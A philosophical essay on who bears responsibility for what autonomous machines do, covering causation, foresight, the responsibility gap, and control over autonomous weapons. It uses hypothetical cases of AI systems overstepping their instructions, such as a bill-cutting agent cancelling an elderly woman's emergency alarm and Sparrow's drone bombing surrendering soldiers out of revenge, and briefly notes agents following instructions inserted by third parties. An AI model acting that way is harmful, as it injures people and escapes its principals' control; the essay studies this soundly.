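# Responsibility for the outputs of autonomous machines and the role of user instructions

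## What it means to be responsible for a machine's output

An autonomous machine chooses at least some of its means or targets without a person approving each choice. Examples include weapons that pick their own targets, self-driving cars, chatbots, and software agents that book and pay on someone's behalf. The machine's output is anything it produces or does, such as a text, an image, a payment, a turn of the wheel or a strike. Most outputs start with an instruction from a user, which may be an order, a prompt, a goal or a destination. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how to divide responsibility for the output among the user, the developer that built the machine and the provider that runs it.

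Suppose two people use the same software agent, which has access to their bank accounts and contracts. Anna tells it to pay the plumber's invoice of 300 euros, and it does. Ben tells it to cut his household bills, and it cancels the contract for his mother's emergency alarm. A week later she falls and lies on the floor until morning. Anna specified the output, so she is as responsible for the payment as if she had made it herself. Ben specified only a goal. Is he responsible for the cancellation, or only for having set the machine to work?

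### Four senses of "responsible"

"Responsible" has several senses, and Ben may be responsible in one sense but not the others. The weakest is causal responsibility, which requires only that something he did contributed to the outcome. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. Causing the explosion doesn't by itself make them blameworthy.

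A person is answerable for an action when others may rightly ask them to explain and justify it, whether or not they are to blame. Some philosophers use "answerability" more narrowly, for what an action reveals about a person's judgments, but the plain sense is enough here. Ben's sister can ask him why he gave a machine unrestricted access to the family's contracts, and "the machine chose it" is a poor answer. Blameworthiness usually requires fault as well, such as malice, recklessness or negligence. If Ben had good reason to think that the agent would leave safety contracts alone, he may owe his mother an explanation and an apology without deserving blame.

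Liability is legal responsibility, and it need not coincide with any of the kinds of responsibility described above. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives examples. Employers pay for harm that their employees do at work, and owners pay when a dangerous dog bites, because the law makes them bear the risk. A person can also cause harm and owe nothing, because the law does not treat that kind of conduct as a source of liability. A court order that a company pay for a chatbot's output therefore does not by itself show that anyone at the company did wrong.

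### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, which are each necessary and together sufficient. The person must have had enough control over what they did and known enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John seems to have an excuse if he thought the button was a light switch, or if he knew what it did but had no idea that Mary was there. On most views, the excuse fails if his ignorance is his own fault, for instance because he threw away the operating booklet unread or missed an obvious warning sign.

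Philosophers disagree about how precisely John must have foreseen the result. Some, including Michael Zimmerman, require him to have believed that Mary might break her arm, the specific kind of event that occurred. Others, such as John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, think it is enough for him to have believed that someone might get hurt. This disagreement matters a great deal for users of autonomous machines. Ben never thought of a cancelled alarm, but he could easily have thought that the agent might cancel something a relative depended on. Users who name only a goal are nearly always in this position, able to list the kinds of trouble that might follow but not to say which one will.

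Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen hold that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it goes back to some earlier act that they knew at the time to be wrong. This argument could excuse almost everybody. Someone who skips a manual rarely thinks of this as wrongdoing, so on this view they are not to blame for their ignorance or for whatever follows from it. Critics reply that this excuses too many people who plainly deserve blame, such as a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy. The more common standard, and the one used for the cases below, is reasonable foreseeability, meaning what the person could fairly have been expected to foresee.

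### The but-for test and its limits

For the causal part, courts in the English-speaking world start from the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the act. According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the test is appealing because it isolates something people care about, which is whether the act made a difference. Ben's instruction meets the test because the alarm would have worked without it.

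The person who sold Ben the computer also passes the test, which is far too broad. The literature has many similar examples. A railwayman delays a train, which is hit by a flood much later and much further down the line. A doctor fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, and the child conceived as a result grows up to commit a murder. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dead president whose grandmother gave birth to his mother. That birth was necessary for his death, but nobody would call it the cause.

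Courts address this with a second requirement, "proximate cause", which excludes coincidental and unforeseeable harms. It also breaks the causal chain when a later person causes the harm voluntarily and with great fault. That person must be a responsible agent, which rules out small children and people who are very drunk. A machine would not qualify either. At least under this doctrine, Ben can't blame the software agent the way he could have blamed a thief who stole the alarm.

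The test can also be too strict. Suppose two fires meet and burn down a house, and each was enough to do so alone. The house would still have burned if either fire had been absent, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Formal models of actual causation were built partly to handle such cases, and they become relevant to the launch decided by several people.

The test also doesn't specify what to imagine in place of the act. If Ben had not told the agent to cut his bills, he might have gone through the contracts himself and cancelled the alarm by mistake, or he might have given a more careful instruction. In the cases below, the alternative is a world in which the user gives the machine no instruction and things otherwise take their course.

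### Why one instruction can yield different outputs

Anna's instruction left the machine almost nothing to decide. Ben's left it nearly everything, and what it decided depended on more than his words. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes an agent's way of acting as a mapping. Into it go the task and the history of what the agent has observed and done, and out comes a probability for each possible next action. Simplified, and with the machine's model of the world written as a separate ingredient, this becomes:

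output = f(instruction, model of the world, observations)

The model of the world is the machine's internal representation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict the effects of its actions. Depending on this model, the same instruction from Ben can lead to different outputs. Suppose the bank statement reads "emergency alarm, Mrs Weber", and the agent's model connects alarms with old people who fall. An agent built to avoid harm then keeps the alarm and cancels a streaming service. If the statement instead reads "service contract 4471", the agent identifies the alarm only as the most expensive item and cancels it. Because Zhu's mapping yields probabilities, the output could differ even if all three ingredients stayed the same.

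*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent which performs close enough to optimally over a wide enough range of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof reconstructs that model from the agent's choices. It covers environments that the agent can observe completely, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to environments that the agent can observe only in part. This complicates the knowledge condition, because it suggests that a machine good enough to carry out instructions like Ben's across many situations contains predictions about what its actions will lead to. Ben is supposed to have foreseen those consequences, but he can't see the machine's predictions.

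### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave its name to the worry that nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias starts from the ordinary division of labour, in which the operator answers for what a machine does as long as it works to specification, and the manufacturer answers for its flaws. The manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, from which the operator learns what to expect.

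Responsibility is harder to assign when machines learn while in use. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the terrain, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses that experience to steer. The vehicle falls into a hole, although the operator gave no steering command and the programmer chose a suitable algorithm and wrote it correctly. Its decision rested partly on data it gathered after landing. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Matthias concludes that there is a growing class of machine actions for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible, because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions".

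Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies the argument to present-day software agents and their users. Users can't predict how an agent will act, even when they wrote the prompt. The agent may have aims its developer never intended, follow instructions that a third party has inserted into its input, or make a mistake. None of this requires the agent to learn during operation, so the argument no longer depends on learning, as it did for Matthias. Krook proposes making users liable without proof of fault where a risk is common knowledge.

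The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose account of military command comes next, has given the term a sharper definition. A responsibility gap exists when three conditions hold:

- a merely minimal agent does something;
- no one is responsible for it;
- if a human being had done it, that person would be responsible.

A merely minimal agent can form beliefs, decide and act, but can't be responsible for what it does. Requiring such an agent excludes floods and landslides, which kill people without anyone thinking that a culprit is missing. The comparison with a human excludes bad luck, though what counts as bad luck depends on the sense of "responsible". A human attendant who kept the lift at another floor because a conference was emptying out there would have to explain the decision, but would hardly deserve blame. So the lift may leave a gap in answerability but not in blame. Himmelreich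 admits that his definition also covers animals. A fox that kills a neighbour's hens meets all three conditions, though the gap troubles few people.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that people can be responsible for harm they couldn't control when it happened if they knowingly took the risk. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure may come, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during a seizure. The chapter puts the occupant of a self-driving car in the same position, because that person knows that cars hit people, even without knowing when or where this one will. It allows that nobody may be responsible when the consequences were unforeseeable. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reaches a similar view by analogy with the law of principals and agents. It holds that users who delegate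 to an AI agent remain responsible for its foreseeable actions, provided that no one has hidden malicious instructions in the model or the tool.

Matthias anticipated some of this. In a footnote, he grants that people can predict such machines statistically, but argues that a figure like "97% of lifts run close to their best" doesn't help decide who is responsible because it doesn't guarantee against error. This seems too quick, since nobody had a guarantee in the epilepsy case either, and the driver's knowledge of the risk still counted against them. Matthias's argument supports the narrower claim that a user often neither controls nor foresees the particular output. Himmelreich's own condition, robust tracking control, depends on whether controlling the risk is enough for responsibility.

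### Four questions for every case

The disputes so far concern causation, control, foresight and the part that other people play. Each of them gives a question that one can put to any case:

1. Would the output have occurred without the instruction?
2. Would the instruction have produced it in similar situations?
3. What could the user foresee?
4. Whose other choices made a difference?

The four questions are easy to answer for Anna. The payment would not have happened without her instruction, the same instruction would have produced it on any ordinary day, she knew what would happen, and no one else's choice mattered much. Ben's case also passes the but-for test, but it fails on the second question because a different label on the bank statement would have saved the alarm. On the third, he could not have predicted that the alarm contract in particular was likely to be cancelled, but he could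 have guessed that something of the sort was possible. On the fourth, other choices did matter, since the developer let the agent cancel contracts without asking and the alarm company accepted the cancellation without calling anyone. Ben therefore bears some responsibility, but how much blame he deserves depends on details that the story leaves out, such as whether he had seen the agent make a mistake like this before.

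Philosophers test these answers by comparing pairs of cases that differ in only one feature. If the verdict on responsibility changes, that feature made the difference, and an account that treats the two cases alike has a problem. Real events are poorly suited to this because two car crashes or two lawsuits differ in dozens of ways.

Invented pairs of cases can also differ in more than one feature. The handbook chapter compares a scientist who stumbles and drops a tube of poison with one who drops it on purpose to kill her colleagues. We judge them differently, but the scientist who stumbles lacks both the intention to kill and control over her fall. The treadmill pair is cleaner because only John's belief about the button changes. In both versions he presses the same button and Mary breaks the same arm. We can also change one feature of Ben's story by adding a sentence to his instruction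 that tells the agent to leave his mother's contracts alone. If the agent cancels the alarm anyway, his mother still spends the night on the floor, but most people would blame Ben less and scrutinize the developer more.

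## The ordered air strike: does the outcome depend on the order?

Most of the argument about responsibility gaps since Matthias concerns weapons, and its standard case comes from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). An uncrewed aircraft directed by sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the aircraft acted deliberately and for reasons. It may have judged that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it may have wanted revenge for other robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one when the aircraft has no pilot.

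Sparrow thinks an army fights justly only if someone can answer for the people it kills. He argues that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. The laws of war also depend on someone being responsible, since a rule against attacking civilians has to be addressed to someone who decides on attacks. Sparrow accepts that wars produce accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that make this the normal result, among which he counts anti-personnel mines.

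### Sparrow's argument by elimination

Sparrow considers three candidates and rejects each of them.

The first candidate for responsibility is the programmer. If the manufacturer warned its customers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes over the responsibility. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

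The commander is a stronger candidate, and Sparrow admits that unpredictability alone is no excuse. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells will miss, and is still responsible when they do. But a shell doesn't choose where to land. If the aircraft really chooses its targets, the commander's orders influence its actions but don't determine them. The more autonomous the machine, the less control the commander has, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold the commander responsible.

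The only remaining candidate is the machine. We could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or scrap it, but this would be punishment only if we would feel we had wronged the robot when we learned it was innocent. Such a robot would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would save no one, because its death would matter as much as the soldier's.

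Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to bear the responsibility themselves. Using the weapons is therefore unfair either to the victims, because nobody is held responsible for their deaths, or to an officer, who is punished for something the officer couldn't control. Requiring a human to approve every strike would avoid the problem, but Sparrow doubts that armies will keep doing this, because air combat is becoming too fast for human reactions and the radio link to the operator is an obvious target.

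Sparrow's argument is weakest on the commander. It relies on a general principle that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. The legal doctrine of proximate cause includes a similar principle, but only a responsible agent can break the causal chain, and Sparrow denies that the aircraft is one. He therefore needs a machine autonomous enough to relieve the commander of responsibility but not enough to be responsible itself. He uses child soldiers to show that this is possible, but the example seems to suggest the opposite. When armed children massacre a village, most people blame the adults who armed them, and blame them more because the children can't bear the guilt.

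Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, also object to the comparison with a human pilot. They argue that if the machine can't respond to moral reasons, it makes more sense to compare it to a young child, and nobody finds it troubling that young children escape blame. This is a good reason not to blame the machine, but the relatives of the dead soldiers still want to know who will answer to them.

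### Control as tracking

Himmelreich (2019) gives the fullest reply on the commander's side in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*. He accepts much of Sparrow's argument, including, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control and that a responsibility gap would be a serious problem. He denies only that the commander lacks control. In his main example, which differs slightly from Sparrow's, a drone ordered to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets bombs surrendering soldiers because it wrongly identifies them as legitimate. Himmelreich calls this an error of belief, whereas Sparrow's aircraft commits an error of intent.

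He defines robust tracking control in three clauses. A commander has control over whether an outcome occurs if:

1. there is an order that the commander can give;
2. the outcome would occur if the commander gave it, in all relevantly similar situations;
3. the outcome would not occur if the commander did not give it, again in all relevantly similar situations.

"Order" covers any description of a mission that the machine can process, so the definition applies to instructions in general. One can also write it compactly. Let X(s, o) be 1 if the outcome occurs in situation s after order o, and 0 if it does not. The commander controls the outcome if there is an order o such that, for every relevantly similar situation s,

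X(s, o) = 1 and X(s, no order) = 0.

The third clause is the but-for test, extended from the actual situation to similar ones. The second clause is new, and it is the reason Himmelreich needs the similar situations. Suppose a commander orders a missile fired at an empty hillside, and it strays and destroys an arms depot that nobody knew about. On the standard logic of such conditionals, which goes back to David Lewis, "if she gave the order, the depot would blow up" is true simply because she gave the order and the depot blew up. If we considered only the actual situation, she would therefore meet the second clause by luck. She no longer meets it once we include similar situations, because in most of them the missile hits the hillside.

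Himmelreich offers this as a sufficient condition for control and says his argument doesn't need a necessary one. To refute the claim that commanders have no control, he only needs to find one thing they do control. It would work poorly as a necessary condition, because if a second commander would have ordered the same strike anyway, the third clause fails for both. Himmelreich sets this problem aside by assuming that no two commanders have authority over the same thing.

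A commander who fails this sufficient condition for control may still have control of some other kind. Yet in the second of his two cases, Himmelreich concludes from such a failure that the commander has no control over the particular strike. Read charitably, he is granting defenders of the responsibility gap something they already believe.

### Two orders and a hundred situations

In the case called Command 1, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a certain enemy compound at a specific time, and it does. If the weapon is reliable, the same order would have led to the same result in every similar situation, and without the order the compound would not have been bombed. The commander therefore controls the bombing, which refutes the claim that nobody ever controls what autonomous weapons do.

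Command 2 is closer to what worries people. The commander orders the weapon to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, and has no contact with it during the mission. The weapon identifies a target that it must attack immediately or not at all, and it attacks. The target turns out to be legitimate.

An invented example shows the difference in numbers. Suppose the target in Command 2 was an ammunition truck at a ford, and there are 100 situations similar to the actual one, with the same weapon, region and order but different cloud cover and road traffic. The weapon bombs the truck at the ford in 30 situations, some other legitimate target in 45, something it should have spared in 5, and nothing in 20. If the commander gives no order, the weapon stays in its hangar. For comparison, the first row of the table gives the figures for Command 1 with a perfectly reliable weapon.

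| Outcome | With the order | Without it | Does it follow the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command 1: the weapon bombs the compound | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Command 2: the weapon bombs the truck at the ford | 30 | 0 | No |
| Command 2: the weapon bombs something it should have spared | 5 | 0 | No |
| Command 2: the weapon bombs some target | 80 | 0 | No |
| Command 2: the weapon flies, and bombs some target or none | 100 | 0 | Yes |

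Every row passes the but-for test, because the "without it" column contains only zeros. The truck would not have blown up without the order. But this truck usually survives when the same order is given, so the order doesn't reliably lead to its destruction.

Himmelreich calls the destruction of this truck a particular outcome (A) and the outcome in the last row a probabilistic outcome (B). He treats each as a set of possible worlds. A contains the worlds in which the weapon flies and bombs this target, and B contains those in which it flies and bombs some target or none, so A is a strict subset of B. The commander in Command 2 has robust tracking control over B but not over A, and Himmelreich argues that control over B is enough for the control part of responsibility.

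The first row holds only if the weapon is perfectly reliable. If the bomb fails to release in one of the hundred situations, the figure drops to 99 and the second clause is false. Strictly, the commander would then no longer control whether the weapon bombs the compound, which is absurd. Himmelreich could exclude malfunctions from the relevantly similar situations, but he deliberately leaves open how to define these. He also mentions that one could restate the condition in terms of probabilities, and 99 would then meet a high threshold. But Command 1 and Command 2 would then differ only in degree, and someone would have to explain why 99 is enough and 80 is not.

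That may not matter much. Miller (2025) treats control as a matter of degree and lists ways to increase it, such as limiting the weapon's range and firepower and preventing it from learning during a mission. Nathan Wood similarly argues that operational constraints and targeting parameters fixed in advance can keep responsibility clear for weapons that nobody supervises in flight. How closely the strike follows the order depends partly on how the commander writes it. In the invented example, a commander who confined the patrol to the road through the ford, for the ten minutes when the truck was due, might raise the 30 to 95.

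### Three claims that cannot all be true

Many people will feel that Himmelreich has changed the subject. They want to hold the commander responsible for what the weapon actually bombed, and outcome B also covers missions on which it bombed nothing. He responds by setting out three claims, of which at least one must be false:

1. The commander does not have control over outcome A, the particular strike.
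2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for outcome A.

Philosophers have rejected each of them. On Himmelreich's reading, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza would reject the first, because they use a weaker notion, guidance control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains that guidance control has two conditions. The process that leads to the person's decision must respond to reasons, so that strong reasons to act differently would have changed the decision in a wide enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees that a stranger outside needs help but still can't leave the house fails this condition. The process must also be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing.

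Guidance control doesn't require that the person could have brought about a different result. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't influence how it lands, but they chose to rely on it and knew it was random, so they can't blame it for the result. A commander who leaves the choice of targets to a machine is in much the same position. The analogy is imperfect, because a coin has no reasons and an autonomous weapon may have something like them. If the weapon's selection of targets is part of the process that led to the strike, then whether the weapon responds to reasons is also relevant.

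Three groups of philosophers reject the second claim. Believers in moral luck hold that people can be responsible for how things turn out even when this was beyond their control. On this view, if two commanders are equally rash, only the one whose drone happens to meet surrendering soldiers is responsible for deaths. Tracing theorists would treat the commander like the driver with epilepsy, because she couldn't control the strike but did control the order that led to it. Rational-relations theorists, such as Susan Wolf and Angela Smith, hold people responsible for whatever reflects their judgments and attitudes. A strike on surrendering soldiers might reflect how little thought the commander gave to who else was in the region.

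Himmelreich himself rejects the third claim. He thinks the intuition that the commander is responsible for the bombing confuses whether the commander has to answer for something with what exactly the commander has to answer for. He agrees that intuition is clear on the first question, but thinks it gives little guidance on the second. The commander didn't select the soldiers, so the sensible thing to demand is a justification for taking the risk. Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer whose machine picks one of two victims at random, since nobody would excuse the killer on the grounds that the machine chose the victim.

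Wood (2024) goes further, writing that in almost all cases some human is responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it.

Himmelreich's choice has a drawback. Suppose two commanders give the same patrol order with the same type of drone. One drone returns with all its bombs, and the other kills forty prisoners. Both commanders controlled the same probabilistic outcome, and Himmelreich explicitly doesn't claim that how things turn out affects their responsibility. But Sparrow wanted someone to be responsible for the deaths. Oimann, in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, makes a related point against other philosophers who say we can always hold responsible whoever risked the harm. Oimann replies that people who believe in the gap are talking about users' responsibility for what the weapon did, and that responsibility for something else doesn't fill that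 gap.

How much this matters depends on the sense of "responsible". For answerability, Himmelreich's position seems good enough. The relatives can ask the commander why she sent a weapon that might do this, and if she has a reason, that is the explanation she owes them. A court needs more to convict her of killing forty prisoners, and a tracing theory provides it with few extra assumptions. On that theory, her responsibility still depends on her control over the order and the risk, but we can still say that she is responsible for the deaths.

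### Is this more than control over deployment?

There is a more basic worry about outcome B. "The weapon bombs some target or none" is true whatever the weapon does. It is also true if the weapon never leaves the hangar, so in the invented example it holds in all 100 situations with the order and in all 100 without it. On this description, the third clause fails and the commander controls nothing. Himmelreich avoids this by adding, in a footnote, that the weapon is deployed in both outcomes. With D for "the weapon is deployed" and T for "it bombs some target", outcome B is

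D and (T or not T),

which is logically equivalent to D. Control over B is control over whether the weapon is deployed, and Sparrow never denied that the commander has that.

Control over deployment may not be enough to make someone fully responsible for what a machine produces. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a fully automated car factory in which a human only presses the start button. One day the robots find that a part is missing, improvise a replacement, and produce a car that nobody designed. The car would not exist if nobody had pressed the button, but Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the person who pressed it entirely responsible for a result they could neither foresee nor control.

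Suppose the commander sends up an unarmed weather balloon instead of the weapon. The balloon flies and bombs some target or none in all 100 situations if she gives the order, and in none of them if she doesn't. She therefore has the same robust tracking control over this outcome as she has over outcome B. But the balloon can't hurt anyone, so control over B can't be what makes her answerable for a bombing.

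The best reply is that B poorly describes what Himmelreich has in mind. He also says that the commander controls "a risk of harm", which does distinguish the weapon from the balloon, because the balloon creates no such risk. In the invented example, the commander's order exposes people in the region whom the weapon ought to spare to a 5 per cent chance that it will bomb some of them. That risk is present in all 100 situations in which she gives the order, including the 95 in which it doesn't materialize, and in none of those in which she doesn't give it. It therefore satisfies the second and third clauses. Himmelreich adds that the commander must have a real choice, with at least one option that doesn't carry the risk.

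On this reading the account is informative, because a commander decides whether to launch the weapon and also sets the level of risk by choosing the area, the time and the permitted types of target. If a narrower patrol would have reduced the risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent with little military disadvantage, she has to justify the extra risk.

It also offers a way to get from answerability to blame, which Himmelreich leaves open. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare a drunk driver who causes an accident with a careful, sober one who had the sun in her eyes. Both exposed other people to some risk, but only the drunk driver's risk was morally unacceptable, and only he is to blame. They use the term "control gap" for cases where a machine creates an unacceptable risk because it falls short of the moral control that it ought to have or at least imitate. They think this idea should replace that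 of the responsibility gap, which they consider incoherent. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) instead proposes dividing the concept of a responsibility gap into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

Oimann reports a similar proposal by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who use the example of a bridge. Engineers must build it to withstand a specified range of conditions. If it collapses within that range, at least one person is responsible, such as the engineer or a driver whose lorry was too heavy, but if it collapses in conditions beyond that range, possibly nobody is. A comparable standard for weapons would specify how reliably they must tell soldiers from civilians. Nobody would then be to blame for some deaths, but the commander could still have to explain why she accepted the risk.

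### What the commander could foresee

The appeal to risk works only if the commander knew about the risk or should have known. Himmelreich thinks this condition is usually met. Armies test new weapons and tell commanders how often the weapons malfunction, and commanders are expected to foresee more when more is at stake. He says the possibility that a weapon may sometimes attack the wrong people is "trivial enough for anyone to foresee".

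This is convincing for his own case, in which the drone misidentifies the soldiers. It is less convincing for errors of intent, to which he believes it carries over because a malfunction is foreseeable whatever its cause. The commander cannot tell from a misidentification rate of 2 per cent in testing whether an aircraft will want revenge after losing other robots. On the stricter view of foresight, which requires her to have expected the specific kind of event that occurred, she would have an excuse.

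Miller argues, more convincingly, that commanders and politicians who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are responsible if they use it anyway and it does unjust harm. Not knowing exactly what it would do is no excuse, because they knew they were ignorant. In Sparrow's case, either the army had studied how the aircraft reacts to losses, and the commander should have known the results, or it had not, and she sent an armed machine with unknown motives into a war, which looks worse. She has an excuse only if the army assured her, credibly and falsely, that it had ruled such behaviour out.

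Foresight also limits how much a probabilistic outcome can include. Himmelreich asks how improbable a particular outcome can be and still count as part of a probabilistic one, but doesn't answer. If the patrolling drone somehow crosses two borders and sinks a ferry, that fits "some target or none" as well as hitting the truck does. It would be hard to say that the commander took that risk unless someone could have told her it existed.

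### Meaningful human control

Robust tracking control concerns the connection between the order and the outcome, not how the machine decides. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead start from the machine. "Meaningful human control" was already a slogan in the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons, but they complained that nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. Their theory adapts Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control by counting the machine as part of the process through which people decide and act. It sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

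The first condition, tracking, requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The weapon would have to detect whether there were children at the target and hold its fire if there were. It must also rely on relevant features. The paper describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photos it had learned from contained snow. It worked well until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A weapon that recognized soldiers by a similarly accidental feature would fail the condition even if it had never hit a civilian.

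The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the machine must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but think its use is the army's business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because of poor training. Nobody meets both parts, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude there is a responsibility gap.

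They are also less optimistic than Himmelreich about what commanders will know. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before each deployment, including the weapon's accuracy, its ability to obey the law in that place, the chance that the enemy will hack it, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. Commanders may be unable to assess all this, even if official procedures require it.

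The two accounts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same strike. In a variation on Command 1, children have wandered into the compound in 10 of the 100 similar situations. A weapon that can't recognize children bombs the compound in all 100. The commander has perfect robust tracking control over the bombing, but if she would have wanted to spare the children, the weapon isn't under meaningful human control. A weapon that can recognize children doesn't bomb the compound in those 10 situations but does in the other 90. It satisfies the tracking condition, but the commander loses robust tracking control over the bombing, because it no longer follows her order in every similar situation. She keeps control only over a more complicated outcome, in which the weapon flies and bombs the compound unless there are children in it.

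It would be strange if she were less responsible for the bombing when she uses the better weapon and no children are there. This is another reason to treat Himmelreich's condition as sufficient but not necessary. A person can be just as responsible for the result when her instruction is followed less rigidly.

A lack of meaningful human control doesn't excuse the commander either. If she knows that a weapon can't recognize a surrender and sends it against troops who are likely to surrender, she deserves more blame than if the weapon could recognize one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven even say that a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war is under meaningful human control when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, because it is responding to her reasons, even though they are bad. Their conditions for meaningful human control are mainly useful before anyone gives an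 order, as requirements for designing the weapon and training its users.

The weapon's developers, whom Sparrow ruled out first, may also be responsible. He thought that a manufacturer could pass on its responsibility by disclosing the weapon's limitations. A warning does give the commander information she needs, and she has less of an excuse if she ignores it. But it is hard to see why a company that sells an aircraft capable of bombing prisoners out of revenge should be free of responsibility because it disclosed this. Miller argues that designers, manufacturers and operators who knew about the danger share responsibility with the commanders and politicians who decided to use the weapon. Their responsibility wouldn't reduce the commander's because, as Oimann points out, there is no fixed amount of responsibility for an outcome that has to be divided among the people involved.

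## The random killing machine, the failed rescue and the human soldier: comparable cases

Few people have settled intuitions about who is responsible when a drone decides on its own to bomb prisoners. Philosophers therefore compare the strike with cases in which someone is clearly responsible and which share some feature with it, such as that nobody chose the particular victim. They mostly disagree about whether responsibility in those cases depends on something the drone strike lacks.

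### Random Killing

In Himmelreich's example Random Killing, a killer uses a random machine that always kills exactly one of two victims, and this time it kills victim 1. In half of all similar situations it would have killed victim 2, so the killer lacks robust tracking control over the death of victim 1. He is still plainly responsible, which Himmelreich attributes to the killer's control over the death of one or the other.

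Himmelreich also explains why we still say that the killer is responsible for victim 1's death. He suggests that this sentence may be true even if the killer is responsible because he controls whether one of the two dies. That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with his answer to the trilemma, where he denies that the commander is responsible for the particular strike. If the sentence about the killer can be true on these grounds, a similar sentence about the commander should be too. Himmelreich leaves the matter to the semantics of such sentences.

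The differences between the cases favour the commander. The killer's machine is certain to kill someone, whereas a patrolling drone may return without having hurt anyone it should have spared. The killer also wants someone to die. Himmelreich admits that this is an important difference, since one could argue that the killer is responsible only because of his bad intentions.

Suppose instead that the machine has a hundred settings, chooses among them at random, and kills one of the victims on only five. The killer starts it hoping for a death and gets one. He is still a murderer, so certainty doesn't matter much when someone is trying to kill. Now suppose the machine is a pump that will drain a flooded village, and a fault gives it the same 5 per cent chance of electrocuting one of two people standing in the water. The operator knows this but wants only to save the village. If one of them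 dies, she has to explain why the pump couldn't wait until they had moved, and whether she deserves blame depends on her explanation. The verdict on the original killer was obvious largely because of his malice. Without it, the example supports little more than answerability for a risk, which is all Himmelreich claims for the commander.

### Failed Rescue

Unlike the previous case, Himmelreich's Failed Rescue involves no malice. An injured climber will die unless someone rescues him, and everyone knows the rescue is dangerous. The commander of a mountain rescue team orders her rangers to attempt it. They fail, and the climber and one ranger die.

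Himmelreich uses the failed rescue to argue against the idea that people are responsible only when things go as they intended. The rescue commander wanted the opposite of what happened, yet others can ask her why she took the risk, and she may owe an apology to the people it harmed. She deserves blame only if she was negligent or reckless, which depends on the evidence she had and on what her role allowed her to risk.

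| | Random Killing | Failed Rescue | Patrolling drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the order make a death certain? | Yes | No | No |
| What does the person in charge want? | A death | To save a life | To destroy legitimate targets |
| Who runs the risk? | Two captives | Rangers who know the danger, and a climber who would otherwise die | Anyone in the region, with no say in the matter |
| What settles who dies? | Chance | The dangers of the mountain | The machine's selection of targets |

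Failed Rescue is closer to the drone strike in certainty and intention, but further from it in who bears the risk. Rangers choose a dangerous job, and they can judge the weather and turn back. The climber has everything to gain from the rescue. Soldiers who have surrendered never agreed to the patrol and gain nothing from it. This difference does little to weaken the argument about answerability, because the prisoners' relatives have, if anything, a better claim to an explanation than the family of a ranger who had some say in taking the risk. But the rescue commander's innocence does not show that anyone who sends out a drone with good intentions is also blameless.

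The climber's death is a separate problem because he would have died without the order too. The order therefore fails the but-for test for his death, and the rescue commander had no robust tracking control over it. Strictly, she controlled the risk to her rangers and the climber's chance of survival. Yet the climber's family will also want an explanation, and she can hardly tell them that he would have died anyway. Perhaps she owes them an account of how she carried out her duty to rescue him, rather than of his death.

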